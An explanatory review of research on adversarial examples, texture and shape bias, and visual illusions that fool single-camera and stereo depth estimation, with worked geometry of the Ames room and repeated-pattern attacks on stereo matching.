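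Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features makes networks easier to attack, using toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap were easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. They then used a tool that estimates which features are active to study a real image classifier, ResNet-18. A strong attack increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, which is consistent with attacks working by combining many small contributions. Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. However, they could not test whether reducing overlap would make a real network safer, because they have no way to change the overlap directly.

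Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to such a test. In toy networks with enough room for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When there was too little room and features overlapped, attacks appeared, and those the optimiser found closely matched those calculated from the overlaps. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features, and so their overlaps, in the same way, compared with 5% when the arrangement was left to chance.

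They then trained vision transformers, image models that compare every part of a picture with every other part, and narrowed the last layer before the answer. An attack that made one of these models classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", in line with the overlaps between those classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had two numbers to represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 0.16 when it had ten. The narrowest models also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 58.7% instead of 89.3%. But a common training setting that keeps a network's weights small had a similar effect without a narrowed layer.

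Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. Their explanation is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' argument, since a useful feature might be fragile because it overlaps with others. Interference might also explain why optimised patches often look like nothing in particular, although all these experiments used small digital changes rather than patches.

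### Texture or shape?

Stickers leave the outline of a stop sign intact, so a network that went mainly by outlines should resist them. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that the usual networks of the time went mainly by texture. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small filters.)

The main experiment set shape against texture. A program repainted photographs of objects with the surface pattern of something else, producing 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories. Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among those that matched one of them, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and three other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

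One reason networks learn texture may be that they need little else to classify ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline. The correct class was still among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. ResNet-50 can also learn to favor shape. When they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained ResNet-50 on the result, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

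This was the standard view for years, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes it and finds three flaws in the experiment. First, repainting an object with a "chair" texture also transferred the colours of chairs and bits of their outlines, so a network that answered "chair" may have recognised those. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled far more of the image than the shape did. Third, the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category in outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

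Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or into a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the results. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images:

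| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet50 depends mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence.

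The 28% and the 80% don't fairly compare reliance on shape with reliance on texture. The researchers found that, at nearly the same settings, the filter left about half of the texture in an image, while the fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two pieces meet. It is safer to compare viewers on the same kind of altered image. When the filter reduced texture, the standard ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost about 2%. The model seems to depend on texture more than people do, even if the old experiment exaggerated the difference.

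Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches and object in particular to reporting only the ratio between shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new test from ten classes that people know by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people know by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, which is practically neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images. But the new figure depends heavily on which classes they picked. Their validation was also a bit circular, because it relied partly on checking that the test gave the results they expected of each training method.

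In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) isolate shape more cleverly. They generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both, which it can't do from texture or other local detail because the pieces are identical. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet scored 23.6% and 77.8%, and the better one had learned from images paired with text. Training on repainted images, the remedy of Geirhos and colleagues, barely improved the score, so those networks may have learned to ignore texture without getting much better at recognising whole shapes.

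On any of these accounts, an older convolutional network relies mostly on small regions of the image. That would help explain how stickers on part of a stop sign can outweigh its outline. This may not hold for every kind of camera system, however. Burgert and colleagues found that removing texture reduced accuracy much more in networks trained on aerial and satellite images than in networks trained on everyday photographs, perhaps because fields and housing estates have no typical outline.

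### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

An object's surroundings also predict its label. In their response to Wallace, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a mediocre network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass "frog". A person also uses the background as a hint, but is unlikely to mistake a horse for a frog because of it.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and placed them on backgrounds from other pictures. Networks could often name the missing object from its background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of objects that they could otherwise recognise. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts if networks misclassify it on just one of many backgrounds. More accurate networks depended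 on the background less.

Networks show the same weakness on unaltered photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from twenty stationary, automatic wildlife cameras. Networks recognised animals very well at the locations used in training but poorly at new ones, although the species were the same. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, so the background is probably not the only cause.

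Doshi and colleagues found that models that scored well on their rearranged pictures also tended to rely more on the object and less on the background. This may be because a model that recognises whole shapes can identify an object with fewer cues from its surroundings.

The designer of a scene can use context to affect how a detector recognises an object without touching the object. The strips that Woo and Lee laid on the ground around a car may have worked this way, or the detector may have mixed up neighbouring pixels.

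### Do people make the same mistakes?

People don't see a rifle when they look at the turtle made by Athalye and colleagues, but they might be able to tell what label a machine would give it. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures that had fooled classifiers, including some that look like abstract patterns or television static, and asked them to guess the machine's label from a list. In eight experiments with five collections of images, people picked the machine's label more often than chance.

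They could have chosen the machine's label without seeing that object in the image. Someone who has to choose between "baseball" and "bagel" for a white pattern with red curves can work out the answer without mistaking the pattern for a ball. The result also depends on which other labels are offered. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and machines. It varied with the images and the task design, and they found none for some well-known types of adversarial image.

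*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) examines whether adversarial changes also influence what people see. Elsayed and colleagues optimised changes to work on many networks at once, then showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. The changes shifted people's answers towards the intended wrong class. People may have been relying on a first impression that a longer look would have corrected.

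In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) used a more sensitive test. They showed people two altered versions of a picture with no cat in it and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. So people are also very slightly sensitive to at least some of the fragile features that mislead networks.

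But a slight preference between two pictures is a much smaller effect than a wrong label. The same alteration can make a network confidently call a vase a cat, while a person still sees a vase and shows a slight preference only because they have to choose. People do share some stronger errors with machines. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that respond to classic illusions of brightness and size somewhat as people do, although the classifiers were trained only on natural photographs.

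## Why do painted walls and distorted rooms fool a single camera?

A network can identify every object in a mural of a street and still be badly wrong about the scene, because the painted cars and trees are all as far away as the wall. A system that has to avoid the wall needs the wall's distance, which a single image does not determine.

### One pixel, many distances

Put a camera at the origin, with $X$ pointing right, $Y$ up and $Z$ straight ahead. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ appears in the image at

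$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad y = \frac{fY}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying all three coordinates by the same positive number $s$ moves the point along its line of sight, towards the camera or away from it. But $s$ cancels in both fractions, so the point stays on the same pixel. Every visible point can move separately in this way, as long as nothing ends up in front of it. Infinitely many scenes therefore produce the same image.

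The painter of a mural in effect slides each point of an imaginary street along its line of sight until it reaches the wall. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 and the wall is 10 metres away. A real car 1.5 metres tall and 40 metres away would be 37.5 pixels tall in the image, and so would a car painted 37.5 cm tall on the wall. If the camera then moves 5 metres forward, the real car grows to 43 pixels and the painted one to 75. Two frames are enough to tell them apart, but a model that estimates depth from one frame at a time can't compare them. (Testers have tried the painted-wall trick on Teslas.)

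### The Ames room

Adelbert Ames Jr. used the same freedom in 1934 to build a room that looks rectangular through a peephole but isn't. Two people standing in its far corners look like a giant and a dwarf. *Stereoscopic Cinema* (2015) notes that film-makers have used the effect, for example in the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy.

Myrov, Gorina and colleagues, in *Understanding the geometrical properties of an Ames room*, worked out its exact shape. Start with an imaginary rectangular room whose far wall is at distance $D$ from the peephole. Then move each point along its line of sight by a factor that depends only on how far left or right it is:

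$$s(X) = \frac{D}{D + X\tan\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle by which the real far wall is turned. Ames's imaginary room was a cube with sides of about 108 cm, with the peephole in the middle of one wall, and $\tan\theta$ was 2/3. The factor is $108/(108-36) = 1.5$ on the left wall, where $X = -54$, and $108/(108+36) = 0.75$ on the right wall. The real left wall is therefore a square with sides of 162 cm, the real right wall is a square with sides of 81 cm, and the far left corner is twice as far from the viewer as the far right one.

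Many other formulas for $s$ would also preserve the image, but most of them would bend the walls. This one keeps them flat. Write $k$ for $\tan\theta/D$ and $(X', Y', Z')$ for the real position of a point, so that $X' = X/(1+kX)$. Solving for the imaginary position gives

$$X = \frac{X'}{1-kX'}, \qquad Y = \frac{Y'}{1-kX'}, \qquad Z = \frac{Z'}{1-kX'}$$

The imaginary floor is the plane $Y = -h$. Substituting for $Y$ gives $Y' = -h + hkX'$, a plane that slopes down to the left. In Ames's room it drops 1 cm for every 3 cm to the left. The same substitution keeps every other flat surface flat, so six flat panels are enough to build the room. Any pattern on them, such as floor tiles, needs the same distortion.

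Now put two people, both 1.7 metres tall, in the far corners of a larger room of this kind, one 3 metres from the viewer and the other 6 metres. The viewer takes the far wall to be straight and places both at the same distance, say 4.5 metres. Each person's apparent height is then

$$H_{apparent} = H \times \frac{Z_{assumed}}{Z_{true}}$$

which gives 1.7 × 4.5/3 = 2.55 metres for the nearer person and 1.7 × 4.5/6 = 1.28 metres for the other. A different assumed distance would change both heights but not their ratio of two to one.

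Many textbooks draw the Ames room wrongly. In *The Ames room and the misunderstood versions and depictions*, Koshmanova, Dvoeglazova and colleagues describe versions with a rectangular front wall and a peephole in its centre. Such a room can match the image of a rectangular one only if its floor and ceiling are folded or curved, and shading can reveal the folds or curves. Myrov and colleagues mention another version that can't produce the right image from any viewpoint. If a room built from one of these drawings failed to fool a camera system, the error in the drawing might be the reason.

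Sources disagree on how much a second eye helps. According to *Stereoscopic Cinema*, two eyes would easily reveal that the room isn't rectangular. But Myrov and colleagues cite several experiments in which the illusion was weaker with two eyes but still worked. They suggest that the plain, evenly coloured walls gave the eyes little to compare apart from the edges.

### What a network uses instead

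A model for monocular depth estimation outputs a distance for every pixel even though the image doesn't determine one. It fills the gap with learned priors, which are assumptions about what scenes usually look like that it has absorbed from its training data. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{scene} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{scene}) \times P(\text{scene})$$

A real street and a perfect mural of it produce the same image, so the first factor on the right is the same for both and only the second can distinguish them. The second is much larger for the real street, because streets are far more common than murals of streets. A network that minimises its average absolute error outputs roughly the median of the possible distances, so here it would output the distances of a real street even if a third of such images showed murals. Real murals are rarely perfect, and brickwork,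 a visible edge or the wrong shadows can distinguish them from real streets, but a model will use such clues only if its training rewarded it for doing so.

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) list the cues that research on human vision has found in single images:

| Cue | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Position in the image | Objects on the ground appear closer to the horizon when they are farther away |
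| Apparent size | Objects look smaller when they are farther away |
| Linear perspective | Parallel lines converge with distance |
| Texture density | Surface texture looks finer with distance |
| Occlusion | A nearer object blocks a farther one (this gives the order but not the distance) |
| Shading | Brightness shows how a surface curves |
| Focus blur | Objects in front of or behind the focal distance look blurred |
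| Haze | Objects kilometres away look pale and bluish |

A skilled painter can put all eight on a wall.

Van Dijk and de Croon then examined which cues one early network, MonoDepth, used to estimate distance in pictures taken from a car. The two likely cues seemed to be an object's size and its position in the image. If the network has learned an object's true height $H$ and measures its height $h$ in the image, the distance is $Z = fH/h$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If it has learned the camera's height $Y$ above a flat road and measures the vertical distance $y$ in the image from the horizon down to the point where the object touches the ground, the distance is $Z = fY/y$. To separate the two cues, they pasted cars into road pictures and changed only their size, only their position, or both. When only the position changed, the network still estimated the distance, though less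 precisely and slightly too high. When only the size changed, its estimate stayed the same.

This would make a network very easy to fool with a painted road. With the camera 1.5 metres above the ground and $f = 1{,}000$, the base of a wall 10 metres away is 150 pixels below the horizon. The network would estimate a distance of 20 metres for a patch of road painted on the wall 75 pixels below the horizon, and 100 metres for one 15 pixels below it. MonoDepth also needed a strong edge where an object met the ground. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted in a fridge and a dog, which weren't in the training pictures, the network treated them as flat road. A mural that smoothly continues the real road might hide that edge.

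Newer models have learned more depth cues. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 large vision models in *DepthCues* on six tasks, such as finding the point where parallel lines meet, matching shadows to objects, or judging which of two patches on a textured surface is nearer. They left each model unchanged and trained a small network to solve each task from the model's internal features. Depth Anything V2, a 2024 model built for depth estimation, came first overall, but no model did well on all six tasks. Models pre-trained on single views were weak on texture density. Models that did better on these tasks generally also estimated depth better, but the test shows only that a model's features contain a cue, not that its depth estimates depend on it.

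### Has anyone put a model in an Ames room?

No one appears to have published a test of a current depth model in a built Ames room. The nearest work uses drawings. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological experiments for neural networks, includes three classic size illusions. In one, the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads or tails at the ends of a line change its apparent length. Some networks showed the human pattern in some of their layers, but for others the length estimates were too poor to interpret.

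Still, we can predict from the geometry which networks would be fooled. The feet of the two people in the far corners are on the same row of the image, because the floor appears level and the far wall appears straight. A network that relied on position in the image, like MonoDepth, would place both people at the same distance and be fooled. One that relied on apparent size would recognise two adults, one half as tall in the image as the other, and correctly place the smaller one twice as far away. A model that uses both cues would have to weigh them against each other, and nobody seems to have measured how today's models do that.

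### Illusions with a measured depth

There is better evidence for flat illusions. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MonoTrap, a dataset of 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like transparent panels with something behind them. A pair of cameras photographed the scenes, and a lidar sensor measured the true depth.

Single-image models such as Depth Anything V2 often output depth only up to an unknown scale and offset, so the researchers used the measured depth to convert the estimates to metres. The illusions can spoil this conversion as well, so the table uses the figures from a more robust fit, which roughly halved the average errors of the single-image models. RAFT-Stereo, in contrast, matches points between two pictures and needs no such help:

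| Model | Pictures used | Average error, as a share of the true distance | Pixels within about 5% of the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 1 | 27.9% | 19.4% |
| Depth Pro | 1 | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 2 | 5.0% | 77.1% |
| Stereo Anywhere | 2 | 3.5% | 80.3% |

At 2 metres, an error of 27.9% is 56 cm and one of 3.5% is 7 cm. The dataset doesn't include the same scenes without the patterns, so it can't show how much of the single-image error the illusions caused.

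*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger collection, the 3D-Visual-Illusion dataset, which has almost 3,000 scenes and covers five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed or drawn pictures, video playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors. Most of the 178,912 training frames come from web videos, and a small part, mainly for mirrors, comes from video generators. These frames have no measured depth. For the web videos, the team estimated depth with Depth Anything V2, outlined each illusion by hand, fitted a plane to the surface around it, and replaced the false depth inside the outline with that plane.

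The test set is smaller, with 617 real frames from 72 scenes that the team filmed with two cameras and a lidar sensor. It contains only paintings, pictures and screens, so the results don't cover holograms or mirrors.

### Pictures fool one camera, mirrors fool two

Yao and colleagues conclude that illusions fool every approach, including stereo matching, but stereo matching did well on MonoTrap. The two results are compatible because they concern different materials.

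Stereo matching finds the same point in the pictures from two side-by-side cameras and computes its distance from the disparity, the point's horizontal shift between the pictures. Both cameras record a painted car where the paint is, so the match gives the distance of the wall, whatever the paint depicts. A mirror has no such marks on its surface, so stereo matching uses the reflections instead. If the mirror hangs 3 metres away and a lamp stands 2 metres in front of it, a correct match puts the lamp's reflection 5 metres away, behind the mirror. Clear glass causes a similar error because stereo matching gives the distance of whatever is behind it.

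Yao and colleagues tested this second case on Booster, another team's collection of indoor stereo pictures with many shiny and transparent objects. The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than two pixels. Comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing columns, because the two datasets differ in image size and distance.

| Method | Paintings, pictures and screens | Transparent regions (Booster) | Other regions (Booster) |
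|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (one picture) | 61.5% | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| RAFT-Stereo (two pictures) | 24.3% | 67.8% | 13.1% |
| Fusion method of Yao and colleagues | 26.7% | 56.8% | 10.1% |

In Booster, RAFT-Stereo's error rate was about five times as high in transparent regions as elsewhere. The single-image model had an even higher error rate in those regions, although its average error was smaller (7.2 pixels against 9.6). It also missed by more than two pixels on nearly half of the ordinary surfaces, so the illusions probably don't account for all of the 61.5%.

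Two pictures don't help much if the model hardly matches them against each other. DUSt3R and VGGT are large models that take several views and combine matching with learned priors. On paintings, pictures and screens, both were wrong by more than two pixels on about 53% of pixels, an error rate closer to Depth Anything V2's than to RAFT-Stereo's. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues.

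### Combining one picture with two

Stereo and single-image depth estimation fail on different materials, so it makes sense to combine them and decide which to trust in each region. Yao and colleagues use a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to help decide. The model receives the left image, both depth estimates, and a question about whether the scene contains mirrors, glass or similar objects. Other networks turn its internal features into a map of how reliable the stereo estimate is at each point. The system then rescales the single-image estimate to fit the stereo one where stereo is reliable, and blends the two.

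In Booster's transparent regions, this lowered the error rate to 56.8%, compared with 68.5% for the best version without the vision-language model, so the model did help. On paintings, pictures and screens, the system was slightly worse than plain RAFT-Stereo, as expected, because the vision-language model is asked only about transparent and reflective objects. The system uses that model's general knowledge to recognise glass and relies on stereo matching for murals. Training took almost 20 days on four H100 processors, and the system has to run the vision-language model for every pair of images.

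Stereo Anywhere, by Bartolomei and colleagues, compares the two pictures in the usual way, without a vision-language model. It also runs Depth Anything V2 on each picture and compares the surface directions in the two depth maps. A network refines the final disparity step by step from both comparisons. The researchers trained it only on synthetic scenes, where ordinary matching nearly always works, so it would have learned to ignore the depth maps. To prevent this, they corrupted one of the two comparisons at random during training, which forced the network to learn when to rely on the other.

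Stereo Anywhere includes a handwritten rule for mirrors. If the single-image estimate is confident and places a surface nearer than the stereo estimate does, the system gives less weight to matches behind that surface. On the full Booster dataset, Stereo Anywhere had an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 17.8% for RAFT-Stereo. Yao and colleagues reported 13.8% for their fusion method and 17.6% for RAFT-Stereo. Stereo Anywhere's larger improvement suggests that a vision-language model isn't necessary for this kind of gain.

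Stereo Anywhere is slower and uses more memory than RAFT-Stereo. For a pair of one-megapixel pictures on an A100 processor, it took 0.63 seconds and 6.3 GB, compared with 0.36 seconds and 2.6 GB for RAFT-Stereo. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 0.03 seconds to process each one.

The rule for mirrors could also cause errors with some paintings. A painted hole makes the single-image depth estimate too large, so the rule doesn't apply. A painted block that seems to stand up from the road makes the estimate too small, which is the same disagreement a mirror produces. The illusions that Bartolomei and colleagues describe in MonoTrap are holes and see-through panels, so good results there may not carry over to painted obstacles.

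### When the surroundings disappear

Many cars and robots will keep estimating some distances from single images. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) studied when such estimates go wrong and how to correct them without a second camera. They collected 468 photographs, about 80% of them outdoor scenes, of street art, murals and large advertisements that suggest depth on a flat or gently curved surface. They outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects on top of it. They then took four random crops from each photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each crop. This gave 1,872 pairs, each made up of a full photograph and one of its crops.

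The photographs have no measured depth, so the researchers looked for bumps that shouldn't be there. On a flat surface, any three neighbouring values $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the model's output change in equal steps, so $a - 2b + c$ is zero. For example, the values 5, 6 and 7 give zero, while 5, 6 and 9 give 2. The researchers put the outputs inside each outline on a common scale, computed this quantity at every pixel, and built two measures from its size.

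The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures how much false structure the model produces. For each pair $i$, let $t_i$ hold two numbers, the sum of the largest 10% of the bump values in the full picture and the same sum in the crop. With $N$ pairs and $\bar{t}$ as the average of all $t_i$,

$$\text{DCS} = \lVert \bar{t} \rVert + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert t_i \rVert$$

The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the result depends on the surroundings. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average bump value in the full picture minus that in the crop, leaving out the smallest tenth of the values in each. Then

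$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i\right| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|\right)$$

Both are zero for a model that reports a perfectly flat surface in both views. As a check, the researchers edited the illusions out of pictures of four scenes. The DCS fell from 861 to 54, and adding noise to the edited pictures raised it to 65 at most.

The scores are less reliable for comparing different models. On a flat road, disparity changes in equal steps from row to row, but distance, $Z = fY/y$, doesn't. A model that outputs distance could therefore get a worse score for the same road. Sharper output also raises the score. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995 and its predecessor 495, a difference Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the newer model's finer detail.

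In one example, Depth Anything V2 predicted a flat surface from the full picture of a road, but large obstacles from a crop showing only the patterned part. Across the Depth Anything models, false structure was generally stronger in the crops. The full picture contains kerbs, a horizon and plain road around the pattern, all of which fit a flat surface. A crop removes most of these and leaves the painted shading and converging lines, which usually belonged to solid objects in the training pictures.

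Cropping also moves the horizon within the frame. Van Dijk and de Croon found that when they moved the crop up or down, MonoDepth's depth map reflected only 71% of the shift. A real camera can lose context similarly, for instance when a lorry hides the road ahead or a mural fills the view.

### Teaching a model to leave flat surfaces flat

The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose is grounded self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from a frozen copy of itself:

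1. The frozen copy estimates depth for the full picture and the crop.
2. A program fits a few simple surfaces to that estimate in a thin ring just outside the illusion, where it is more trustworthy.
3. Inside the outline, training penalises the new model for bumps and for straying from those surfaces.
4. Outside the outline, it penalises the new model for departing from the frozen copy.

Training updated only about 4 million added parameters and took one pass through the data on a single A100 processor. The added parameters then merge into the original model, so it runs as fast as before.

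The DCS of Depth Anything V2 fell by 94%, from 995 to 59, and its CCS by 87%. The fall in DCS slightly overstates the improvement because training penalised almost the same quantity that the DCS measures. A more convincing test used the real pictures of Yao and colleagues, which were not used in training. The share of pixels with a disparity error above two pixels fell from 61.5% to 26.7% on these pictures, close to RAFT-Stereo's 24.3%. But the researchers used the measured depth to set the scale and offset of the single-image estimates, and a car with one camera would have to get these values another way. Errors above five pixels also remained more than twice as common as with RAFT-Stereo (6.6% against 3.0%).

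The correction reduced general accuracy only slightly. On a test that asks which of two points in a picture is nearer, the corrected model was right 96.1% of the time, against 97.1% for a version trained without the penalties inside the illusions and 94.0% for one trained without the penalties outside the outline. Retraining the model's whole encoder, a cruder method, lowered the DCS even further, to 28. But a model that flattened everything would have a perfect DCS, and the retrained model picked the nearer point only 58.5% of the time, not much better than guessing.

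The method reduced the DCS of two other depth models by a little over 40%. It failed on a photorealistic scene in the distance. It also failed on a painted cube that seemed to stick out strongly, possibly because the training pictures contained few such illusions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test it on real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where wrongly predicting a flat surface would be dangerous.

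## When does a second camera fail too?

In tests by Bartolomei and colleagues, two cameras measured distances in flat illusions far better than one did, because both recorded the paint where it was, on the wall. This only works if the software can find the same point in both pictures. On a surface covered in identical stripes, several points match equally well, and choosing the wrong one gives the wrong distance.

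### From two pictures to a distance

Put two identical cameras side by side, a distance $B$ apart, both facing straight ahead. A point at distance $Z$ that lies $X$ to the right of the left camera appears at $x_L = fX/Z$ in the left picture, with $f$ again the focal length, and at $x_R = f(X-B)/Z$ in the right one. In the disparity $d$, $X$ cancels out:

$$d = x_L - x_R = \frac{fB}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

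With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. At 40 metres the disparity is 3 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance to 30 or 60 metres.

The hard part is finding $d$, which RealSense's *Projectors for D400 Series Depth Cameras*, a white paper from a maker of depth cameras, calls the correspondence problem. Because the cameras are level with each other, a point in one row of the left picture lies in the same row of the right one. A classical program takes a small window around a pixel, slides it along that row, and scores the mismatch at each shift. A simple score adds up the differences in brightness over the window $W$:

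$$C(x,d) = \sum_{i \in W} \left| I_L(x+i) - I_R(x+i-d) \right|$$

The program then picks the disparity that fits best. On a dented bumper or a number plate, one disparity usually fits much better than the rest.

Learned models make a similar comparison. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) describe four stages that most of them share in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*. The model extracts features from each picture, then builds a "cost volume", a table of the matching cost for every pixel at every possible disparity. Next it cleans up the table using the surrounding area. Finally it converts the costs to probabilities and averages the disparities, weighted by those probabilities.

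### Several matches that fit equally well

If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, shifting it by $s$ changes nothing. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. Suppose the object at 10 metres has stripes that repeat every 6 pixels. The correct disparity of 12 pixels fits, but so do 6 and 18. The table shows these candidates, and what becomes of them when the cameras have moved 5 metres closer:

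| Match | Disparity and distance at 10 m | Disparity and distance at 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe too few | 6 pixels, 20 m | 12 pixels, 10 m |
| Correct | 12 pixels, 10 m | 24 pixels, 5 m |
| One stripe too many | 18 pixels, 6.7 m | 36 pixels, 3.3 m |

As the car approaches, the stripes widen in the picture at the same rate as the disparity grows, so the false distances stay at twice and two thirds of the true one, and the same error can persist over the whole approach. A car that drives 5 metres towards a parked van and keeps choosing the first match will measure the van as 10 metres nearer, which is a clue that the distance is wrong. This mismatch is much weaker evidence if the van might be moving.

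Small effects such as sensor noise, a shadow or the edge of the pattern determine which candidate matches best. A program that picks the best match will be either correct or off by a whole stripe. A model that averages the candidates can output a value between them. If it gives 6 and 12 pixels equal probability, it outputs 9, or 13.3 metres, a distance that fits neither match. If it gives 6, 12 and 18 equal probability, it outputs 12, which happens to be correct.

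Blank walls and horizontal lines cause problems for the same reason. A white window matches everywhere on a white wall, and a window on a horizontal line looks the same however far it slides along the line.

### A pattern on the back of a car

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announces a study of this weakness for ACM CCS, a computer security conference held in November 2026. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two universities in Japan, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi worries that sudden hard braking endangers whoever is driving behind.

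An attacker could also make an obstacle seem farther away by changing the pattern. The team found the same underlying weakness across the several sensors, classical algorithms and learned models it tested. That makes sense if the learned models also start from a table of matching costs, because the table already contains the tie before the network refines it.

According to the announcement, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The announcement doesn't give errors in metres or success rates, so it is evidence that the effect exists on a real vehicle, but not of its size or reliability.

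### Why plain repetition can fail

*DepthVanish* seems to contradict this. Earlier researchers had fooled stereo models by adding a repeated texture to the entire image. When Xing and colleagues confined such a texture to a patch, it hardly worked. They then left regular gaps between the repeated pieces and tried the patches digitally on RAFT-Stereo, a learned model, in recorded road scenes from the KITTI dataset:

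| Patch | Example, true distance 7 m | Typical estimates at longer range |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition without gaps | 7.1 m | Close to the true distance |
| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m | About 24 m at a true 20 m |
| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m | Often about 30 m at a true 20 m |
| Both | 14.1 m | Over 40 m at a true 23 m |

An estimate of 14.1 metres means that the model settled on about half the true disparity. Vertical gaps probably matter more because they interrupt each row of pixels, and the rows are where the model searches. (This assumes that "vertical" refers to the direction in which the gaps run.)

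Repetition makes several matches look equally good, but the correct one is always among them, so something else has to favour a wrong match. According to Xing and colleagues, plain repetition creates too little ambiguity within a small patch. This is probably because the patch is surrounded by ordinary car or road, which matches at only one disparity. A model that refines its match scores over a wide area can extend that disparity inwards across the stripes. A pattern that fills the whole picture has no surroundings to supply it.

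Both results can be true. The Florida team's tests included classical algorithms, which often match each pixel using a smaller neighbourhood than RAFT-Stereo does. A checkerboard also has a dark square between every two light ones, so it may resemble the patches with gaps more than the plain ones. The Florida team needed only part of the vehicle to look closer, and the average depths in *DepthVanish* could hide such an effect. The announcement doesn't describe the pattern in enough detail to show which of these differences matters most.

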